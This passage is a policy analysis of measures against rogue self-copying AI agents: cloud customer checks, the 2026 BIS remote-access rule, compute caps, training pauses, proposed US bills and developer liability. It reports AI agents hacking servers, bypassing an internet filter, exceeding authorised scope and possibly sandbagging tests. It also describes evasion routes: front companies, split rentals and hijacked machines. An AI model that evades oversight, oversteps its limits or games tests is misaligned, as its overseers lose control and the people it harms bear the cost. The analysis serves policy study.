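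The department proposed a rule on 29 January 2024 to implement the 2021 order and parts of the 2023 one, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Cloud companies would have needed a written programme for identifying customers, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). They would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identify the beneficial owners.

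If a foreign customer trained a large model, the cloud company would also have reported the expected amount of computing power, the start and end dates, and the customer's security practices. The government could have used "special measures" to make the company close an account or refuse to open one.

The Department of Commerce planned to issue a final rule by the end of 2024, but it doesn't seem to have done so. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed, not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks were based on an earlier order by Trump.

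The unfinished rule would have been more useful against rogue agents than Egan and Heim's scheme, because its identity checks covered foreign customers in general, not just those who trained large models. Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, warned that the rule could be burdensome and that its definition of cloud services included proxy services, which relay a user's internet traffic. Covering proxy services might have helped against agents that use them to hide their location. But a rogue agent with an American front company would not have counted as a foreign customer.

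### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, now requires companies to check who is renting computing power. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could apparently rent the same chips in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and the announcement doesn't mention rogue agents.

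The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

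The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, one takes the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do each second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies by the number of bits in each of the numbers it is working with. An H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps a second with 16-bit numbers:

2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre crosses the threshold when it provides these companies with 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

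TPP measures how fast chips can work, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures how much computation a customer uses in total. Under the BIS rule, a company that rents 800 H100s for a week has a higher TPP than one that rents 700 for three years, although the second company could train a much larger model. The rule's threshold applies to all the customers in the restricted group together, and data centres that share their work as a single system count as one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low", because an earlier rule that the government never enforced would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

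A chip exporter must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, and keep the records. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use unless the exporter first resolves the doubt. The duty extends to indirect customers. A sale may need a licence if the data centre rents chips to an unrestricted company that is training a model for a Chinese one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

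A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts providing restricted customers with computing power above the threshold, according to National Law Review (2026). Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. The public can comment until 19 January, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centres as likely key issues.

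The rule might not survive a legal challenge. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for every part of the rule.

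### Would the rule notice rogue agents?

Suppose rogue agents running an open-weight model have some money and rent chips through an ordinary company with a Canadian owner. If they rent from a data centre in the United States, the rule doesn't apply, because nobody has exported the chips. If the data centre is elsewhere, the company's chips don't count towards the threshold, however many it rents. The data centre might check who owns the company, but it would be looking for owners in restricted countries, so a Canadian owner would pass.

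The agents might be careless enough to rent through a company in Hong Kong, which the rule treats as part of China. Whether they reached the threshold would then depend on the size of the population. Suppose one H100 can run ten agents, an invented but plausible figure for a small model. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, and a population of that size would need 120 chips, about a sixth of the threshold. It would take about 7,580 agents to reach the threshold, or 758 if each agent needed a whole chip.

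The fictional *AI 2027* scenario has about 100,000 rogue instances, which would need 10,000 chips at ten instances per chip. That is 13 times the threshold if the chips are all in one data centre, but the agents could stay below it by renting from 14 data centres with no other restricted customers. Even if they crossed it, the data centre or its chip supplier would only need a licence. An official reviewing the application might ask what the customer was doing, but the agents could keep running if the data centre failed to apply.

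So the rule would expose a rogue population only by accident. This is hardly a flaw, since the rule has another purpose, but politicians shouldn't count it as protection against an outbreak.

| | Egan and Heim's proposal (2023) | Proposed cloud rule (2024) | Remote-access rule (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Anyone above the threshold | Foreign customers | Companies linked to restricted countries |
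| Threshold | Total computation, about the level of GPT-4's training | None for identity checks; large-model training for reports | 12,000,000 TPP |
| Data centres | American providers | American providers and their foreign resellers | Outside the United States |
| Rogue agents renting through an ordinary company | Missed unless they use a huge amount | Checked if the company is foreign | Missed |
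| Status | Proposal by researchers | Apparently never finalised | In force |

### Ways around a stricter rule

A government could write a rule that covers every customer, including those who rent a single chip. Some agents would still get through.

If the rule requires deeper checks only on large customers, agents could split one large rental into many small ones. Some bank customers similarly divide up their money because banks must report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. American law makes this a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to recognise one customer behind several accounts, but American competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell one another.

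Agents could also use false documents or find a person willing to sign for them. Registers of company owners make this harder, but a real person with a clean record can still front for someone else. Identity checks don't help when agents take over a legitimate customer's account. In July, for example, an agent broke into a Modal customer's application, and a more careful check on that customer would have made no difference.

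Some countries may not take part. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a list of high-risk countries and calls for extra checks on customers from them. No such body exists for computing power. The BIS rule offers a way to reach foreign data centres because it applies to American chips wherever they go. The US government could in principle require data centres that buy these chips to identify all their customers, although this would raise the same question about legal authority.

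Customer checks don't apply to people who run agents on their own hardware, or to agents that hijack machines. In Air and colleagues' experiment, every copy spread by hacking, so these checks would not have prevented any.

The population model illustrates the possible effect of an imperfect rule. Suppose that rented chips account for 0.2 of the earlier example's monthly growth rate of 0.3, and hijacked ones for the other 0.1. If checks stop three quarters of the rentals, the growth rate falls to 0.15. The population then settles at about 15 agents instead of 20, and growth overtakes removal after 14.5 months instead of 8.5. But if half of the blocked growth moves to hijacked machines, the population settles at about 17, and the checks delay that point by only two and a half months. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the benefit of checks depends on how easily agents can switch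 from renting to hacking.

Checks could also speed up removal, at least when the attacker rents its machines directly. If investigators trace an attack to a rented server, a provider with good customer records can tell them who is paying for it and close that customer's other accounts.

### Privacy and cost

Cloud customers store valuable secrets on rented machines, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim expect a strong backlash against any rule that weakens this protection. They argue that their scheme doesn't need to weaken it, because the provider already knows how many chips a customer rents, how they are connected and how long they run. This argument works well for large training runs but less well for catching rogue agents, since the same information doesn't reveal whose instructions the agents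 are following. A government that found identity checks inadequate might also be tempted to demand more information.

Foreign governments also object that American companies would be reporting on their citizens to Washington. Allison and Triolo mention that a group of French experts warned President Macron that the 2024 proposal threatened trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. They suggest that developers instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had made its report. This would make the scheme more acceptable, but it would then depend on each government's willingness to pass on bad news about its own companies.

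Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with financial-crime rules, which include customer checks. They think compute checks would be far cheaper because only a few customers would be above their threshold, and those customers could afford them. A few days of paperwork would hardly have mattered for GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. But this argument depends on the high threshold. If a rule covered everyone who rents a chip, providers would have to check many more customers, including students and small companies, so the basic check would have to be quick and cheap.

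Rules also need enforcement. Egan and Heim write that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but customers also became more evasive. A compute rule that took 13 years to work would be of little use if models keep improving at roughly their present pace.

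### Which design would reach the cause

If the November rule leaves Chinese developers such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, with less computing power, the next open-weight model that can copy itself may arrive later. This delay could easily be the rule's largest effect on rogue agents, but it is uncertain because BIS can grant licences and Chinese companies can use other chips. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban on cloud access would push China to concentrate on its own chips or find access elsewhere.

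Identity checks on everyone who rents AI chips would be partly a root-cause measure, because they would permanently limit how fast rogue agents can multiply and so make the next outbreak smaller. They would help most if the main problem is agents' access to machines, and they would also hinder people who misuse open weights. But other people's servers would need better security too, or agents could hijack the machines they can't rent. Providers would need to be able to suspend a suspicious account within minutes, because a model can copy itself to another country faster than a provider can verify a company's owners.

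If the underlying risk is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than alignment, customer checks can address the cause only if they reveal large training runs and a government can stop or change a run it considers too dangerous. Without rules that allow this, officials would learn that a dangerous model was in training but could do little about it. Egan and Heim intend their scheme partly to help enforce such rules, by having providers confirm that a developer complies before giving it access to the chips.

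The scheme would also have to cover computing power that developers own. A laboratory that trains in its own data centre has no provider to check it, and the companies with the most computing power are the most likely to train this way. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of requiring large technology companies to keep the same records about their own use, but leave the details to further research. A limit on frontier training would need those records from the start.

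## Limits on frontier training and scaling

Limits on frontier training act on the earliest cause of an outbreak, because they affect which models exist. If the underlying risk is that capability is growing faster than alignment, these limits address it more directly than bans on agents, takedowns or customer checks do.

Lawmakers can cap the computing power used to train a model, require developers to show evidence of safety before they continue, require a pause after an incident, or ban models with specified capabilities. A single bill can combine several of these.

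### How the four designs work

A compute cap bans training a model with more than a set number of calculations. A regulator can apply it before training begins by calculating the total from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration. Nobody has to test the model or agree on what makes it dangerous. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Under conditional permission, the developer must provide evidence of safety before it can continue. S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would set up a federal testing programme that developers would have to comply with before deploying an advanced system. Like a check before release, this requirement would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the July activity. A stricter scheme would also require permission before a large training run and before staff use the model internally.

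The evidence gets harder to provide as models improve. If a weak model can't copy itself even when testers help it, that is fairly convincing. But once a model can copy itself, the developer has to show that it won't, or that it can't escape. The two Shanghai experiments showed how much a model's copying can vary with the setting, so good behaviour in one test is weak evidence. Above some level of capability, conditional permission might amount to a ban until alignment research improves, and many supporters would see that as the policy's purpose.

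An incident-triggered pause doesn't restrict training until something goes wrong, when a developer has to stop and can restart only after meeting certain conditions. The weakness is that somebody has to notice the incident, and a developer that must stop after finding one has a reason not to look very hard. The rule also has to specify who stops. Stopping only the developer at fault lets its competitors catch up, while stopping everyone means that one careless developer can halt training at all the others.

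A ban on named capabilities forbids models that can, for example, break into computers or resist being shut down. Unlike a compute cap, it still covers these models when more efficient training lets developers build them with less compute. But developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, and useful and dangerous abilities overlap. The ability to find security flaws, for example, helps with both fixing and exploiting them.

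### What the limits change in the population model

In the population model, these limits act on seeding (s) and growth (b) but not on removal (r).

| Design | Effect on s | Effect on b | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Small | Rises more slowly | Training becomes more efficient |
| Conditional permission | Falls, if permission covers tests and internal use | Rises more slowly, if regulators refuse dangerous models | Tests miss dangerous behaviour |
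| Incident-triggered pause | Falls while training and testing stop | Stops rising for a while | Nobody notices the incident, or developers catch up afterwards |
| Ban on named capabilities | Falls, if the ban covers hacking and evading controls | Rises more slowly, if the ban covers self-replication | Nobody can agree which models have the capability |

The benefit of a pause depends on what happens after it. In the earlier example, b doubles every six months and overtakes removal after 8.5 months. Suppose a pause holds b at its starting level for the first six months. If b then resumes its old trend, it overtakes removal after 14.5 months, a delay equal to the full length of the pause. If developers make up half of the lost progress as soon as the pause ends, the crossover comes after 11.5 months. If they make up all of it, the crossover still comes after 8.5 months.

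None of the four designs recalls weights that a developer has already published, so s never falls to zero and copies of those models can spread as fast as before. A pause that binds only the laboratories with closed models may not slow b at first, because rogue copies probably run on open models. The developers of those open models could keep catching up with the leaders during the pause.

### How a compute cap erodes

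Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain per year. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains between about 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold, so a sixfold gain would be slightly above the estimated range.

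If training a model takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, training an equally capable model takes C/gᵗ operations after t years. The table applies this formula to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. The last column shows how many H100 chips could do the training in 90 days, again at 40% of their top speed.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough | H100s for a 90-day run after two years |
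|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Never | about 32,000 |
| 1.8-fold | about 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years | about 9,900 |
| Threefold | about 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years | about 3,600 |
| Sixfold | about 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years | about 900 |

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a regulator would have to lower the cap by two thirds annually to keep the most capable permitted model at the same level. If it becomes six times as efficient, the annual reduction would have to be five sixths. Each reduction also makes the cap harder to enforce, because far more companies could obtain 900 chips than could obtain 32,000 and the enormous data centre needed to run them.

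The future rate is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they hack or copy themselves. Their estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as a better harness or more time to reason. These let a model do more without a larger training run, so the cap could lose effectiveness faster than the table suggests.

AI systems may also speed up research on training efficiency. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was being used in research and development. That estimate concerns overall progress at one company, and more efficient training may account for only some of it. But researchers may need large experiments to discover some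 efficiency improvements, in which case a cap would slow the research that makes it less effective.

A cap can also miss small models that are already dangerous enough. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Qwen3.6-27B, the 27-billion-parameter model from Air and colleagues' demonstration, is probably one of them. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount here, the total would be:

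6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴

That is below the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds in the two American bills described next. A cap could still affect small models indirectly, because developers often train them on the outputs of larger ones.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines a pause, conditional permission and a ban on named capabilities. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

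The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The definition covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, including systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

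The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, and a system with any one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. According to Reason, the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also mentions gaining unauthorised access to secured systems and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down.

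The bill's temporary pause would apply to advanced systems, generally defined as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That is about half the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would affect essentially every leading model. The Standard reports that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

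Under this condition, the pause could last indefinitely if Congress didn't fund the department properly, or it could end before anyone had solved the problem that justified it. A strict ban on modification might also prevent a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous tendency, unless the department made an exception.

Afterwards, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence" (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Its head would adjust the compute threshold every year to keep pace with efficiency gains.

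People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which, according to Common Dreams, means losing the right to do business.

The ban on possession is the closest any of these bills comes to recalling published weights. Qwen3.6-27B broke into servers in Air and colleagues' experiment. On a literal reading of the bill, it therefore has one of the listed traits, and everyone in the United States with a copy would be breaking the law. But the ban would not delete existing copies, and enforcing it would be as hard as enforcing licences for hobbyists.

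### What counts as self-improvement

Critics say that the bill's definitions are too vague for a law that can send people to prison. Reason points out that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The term refers to AI that designs better AI, which then does the same. The magazine also argues that the bill would outlaw existing models, because its sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI.

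This objection is persuasive, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, inadvertently strengthens it. He also wants to ban self-improving AI, but he describes it as AI that can train itself and says nobody can build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI was already rapidly improving itself. A developer could hardly tell from these statements whether its current work would be illegal.

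Lawmakers could replace words such as "greatly accelerate" with measurable tests. Air and colleagues' experiment already gives a success rate for self-replication, so a law could specify a task and a maximum score. Regulators would have a clearer line, but developers might train models to score just below it, and a model might do worse in the test than it would elsewhere. Such a test is much harder to write for automating research, because people and AI systems do that work together and a company could keep a person nominally in charge of each step.

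Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that deals only with recursive self-improvement, and thinks it might attract Republicans. Such a bill would depend even more than a broader one on a good definition of recursive self-improvement.

Khanna is planning a bill of his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. Citing CNBC, Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the bill would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, a new agency would write and enforce the safety rules, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report directly to it. Developers could face criminal penalties for disabling safeguards, logging or kill switches, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. These offences are clearer than the ban, because a prosecutor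 doesn't need to define self-improvement to show that someone switched off a log.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) instead lets developers train what they like, requires them to tell the government about the risks, and gives the commerce secretary power to stop a particular model in an emergency. The forum analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July.

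The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer's duties grow with its revenue and its spending on AI over the past three years:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report when deploying a new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
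| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Let a licensed verification organisation assess whether the safety measures are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

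The verification organisation asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard might permit a lot of risk. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $10 billion, so a model with $11 billion in expected benefits would pass on a simple calculation. An unfavourable assessment doesn't stop the model. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who decides.

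The secretary can issue an emergency order only after finding a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The order can restrict the model's training, deployment and internal use.

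The secretary can start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and can be issued without notice if the danger is too urgent to allow it. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't get around it by training a close copy.

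The order must state what would end it and, if the developer can remove the danger, how to do so. The secretary could therefore keep a model off until the developer had corrected the training that made it dangerous, which would address the cause. But the secretary must lift the order once restarting the model would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer still doesn't understand what went wrong.

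The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives a maximum civil penalty of $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order. Deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. The section would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to reconcile with the separate shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act.

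The reporting duty might have helped in July. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident and, unlike the Kill Switch Act, has no general exception for tests. The bill doesn't define the term, but if it covers an agent reaching the internet during training, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within days of noticing it in late May, more than a month before the July tests. Outside assessors might also have asked whether the team that noticed had told the staff who ran the shared service. An emergency order under either bill would have come too late.

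The bill's threshold is likely to become less suitable over time because the official in charge can raise it above 10²⁶ but can't lower it. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to spare developers who are no longer at the frontier, but a model doesn't become less able to break into a hospital's network when better models appear. If training efficiency triples each year, then in two years a developer could match a model trained at today's threshold with about a ninth of the compute.

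The sponsors also disagree about state laws. The introduced version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (2026) says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of rules.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may proceed without him. Federal audits are untested. If they turn out to be too lenient, states could still enforce stricter ones under Trahan's version, though developers would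 have to follow more than one set of rules.

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and in mid-November Khanna's bill was still only a plan. If the two acts don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has resisted binding rules.

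### What developers did themselves

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Anthropic made its promise in 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company weakened it in February 2026, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

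OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) records that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks and halted external hacking tests.

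On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, an agent in one of its training runs got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press coverage from late September gives no date for a restart.

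OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These pauses show that a developer can stop its own training quickly when it wants to. However, the short pause in August did not remove the agents' tendency to overstep. In September, an agent was again doing something that OpenAI had tried to prevent, although the incident was far smaller than the July attack, which may mean that containment and monitoring had improved.

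Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He thought that within a year, an incident like the one in July could lead to AI taking over the entire internet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

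Khanna replied that Amodei hadn't gone nearly far enough. Evaluators can report a problem but can't slow a company down by themselves, and the parts of the proposal that would depend on what competitors do. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so an agreement needs a way to catch companies that break it.

### Foreign competitors and verification

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected emergency legislation in September, warning that "we will lose the race to China". A long pause that binds only American developers does carry that risk. If Chinese developers are a few months behind and keep going, they could take the lead before the pause ends, and a Chinese model with published weights would be available to everyone.

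The laboratories whose agents are known to have broken into other companies in 2026 are American. Limiting those laboratories would reduce that source of outbreaks even if no other country adopted limits. American chip restrictions might also slow Chinese developers, and Sanders and Casar's bill would make such restrictions part of an effort to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

Khanna wants a treaty with China that bans self-improving AI and lets each side monitor the other's frontier laboratories. He argues that China's leaders don't want to lose control of AI either, and that a more closed society has even more to fear from it. China's restrictions on OpenClaw suggest that it takes the risks of agents seriously. The two countries agreed in September to begin a dialogue about AI risks, which is a much smaller commitment than allowing inspections.

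A treaty would work only if each side could tell whether the other was complying. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check training limits in three steps:

1. Chips occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory.
2. Inspectors look at a sample of chips and compare the records with the developer's account of its training runs. They can repeat parts of the training to check that the account is true.
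3. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can assemble a large secret data centre.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. But many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't gone through serious testing. Nvidia has already taken a more modest step, announcing that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

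These methods are best at finding large training runs. Baker and colleagues consider work that uses thousands of high-end chips. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need only about 900 after two years. Customer checks by compute providers could reveal some smaller runs, but probably not those on a developer's own machines. Verification therefore suits a limit meant to last a few years better than a permanent one, unless governments also monitor much smaller groups of chips.

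### Catching up and lost benefits

A limit could also lead to a sudden jump in capability once it ends. Suppose that nobody trains a frontier model for two years, but research continues and training becomes three times as efficient each year. A training run would then achieve as much as one nine times larger would have before the pause. If developers had also quadrupled their chips, their next models could be equivalent to ones trained with 36 times as much computation before the pause, and nobody would have had a chance to study the models in between.

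A government can reduce this danger by lifting the limit in steps, for example by letting developers double their effective computation every six months and testing each new generation. Conditional permission avoids a single end date. A pause might also discourage investors, leaving developers with fewer chips when it ends than this example assumes.

The value of a pause in frontier training depends partly on what alignment researchers can achieve during it. They don't fully understand existing models, so they would have plenty to study for a year or two, though results aren't guaranteed. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in more capable models, which researchers can't study until someone trains them.

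Limits also delay the benefits of better models, and Johnson warned against smothering American innovation. Under a cap or a pause on new training, people could keep using existing models, so they would lose only the improvement that the next models would have brought during the delay. They could lose much more under a ban on precursor capabilities if it made existing models illegal.

Some of the delayed benefits would help against outbreaks. Better models can find and repair flaws in servers before rogue agents exploit them, which would lower b. The same models would make better attackers if they escaped or somebody published their weights. A government could allow the repair work and still limit the danger by restricting a model to approved users in secure facilities. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could do this, because the secretary can restrict particular uses and users without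 halting the model entirely.

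## Developer liability

Liability makes developers pay for the harm their models cause but, unlike a limit on training, doesn't prohibit them from building those models. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to test a model more thoroughly, isolate its agents better, retrain a model that oversteps, or keep it unreleased. These precautions act on the first three links in the chain of causes, before any agent goes rogue, so liability can address the cause even though a court rules only after the harm.

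Officials also don't need to know which precautions work. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that liability scales automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best placed to find cheap ones. But this works only if a developer expects to pay for roughly as much harm as it causes.

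### What a victim has to prove

In a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, summarizes the usual test as whether the company knew or should have known about the danger.

Strict liability applies regardless of how much care someone took. If a tiger bites a neighbour, for example, its owner must pay, however well the owner trained or guarded it. Strict liability also covers a few especially dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals, and lawmakers applied it to early aviation.

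Product liability requires a defective product and harm caused by the defect. To prove a defective design, a claimant often has to show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one. Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges, and they must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent.

| Kind of law | What someone must prove | Main difficulty in a case like the July attack |
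|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care, which caused the harm | Showing what a careful laboratory would have done |
| Strict liability | An especially dangerous activity, which caused the harm | Persuading a court or legislature that AI development is one |
| Product liability | A defect in a product, which caused the harm | The main model was not on sale |
| Criminal liability | A prohibited act, usually with intent | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted a break-in |

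Negligence looks like the most promising claim for the July incident, because OpenAI had switched off many safeguards and some of its staff had seen similar behaviour in May. However, American courts often reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses, which may be most of the harm a hacked company suffers. The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets anyone who loses at least $5,000 sue. But Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

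Blaming the agent is unlikely to work as a defence. American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a wrong answer from its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, an American court let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot company. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product because the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

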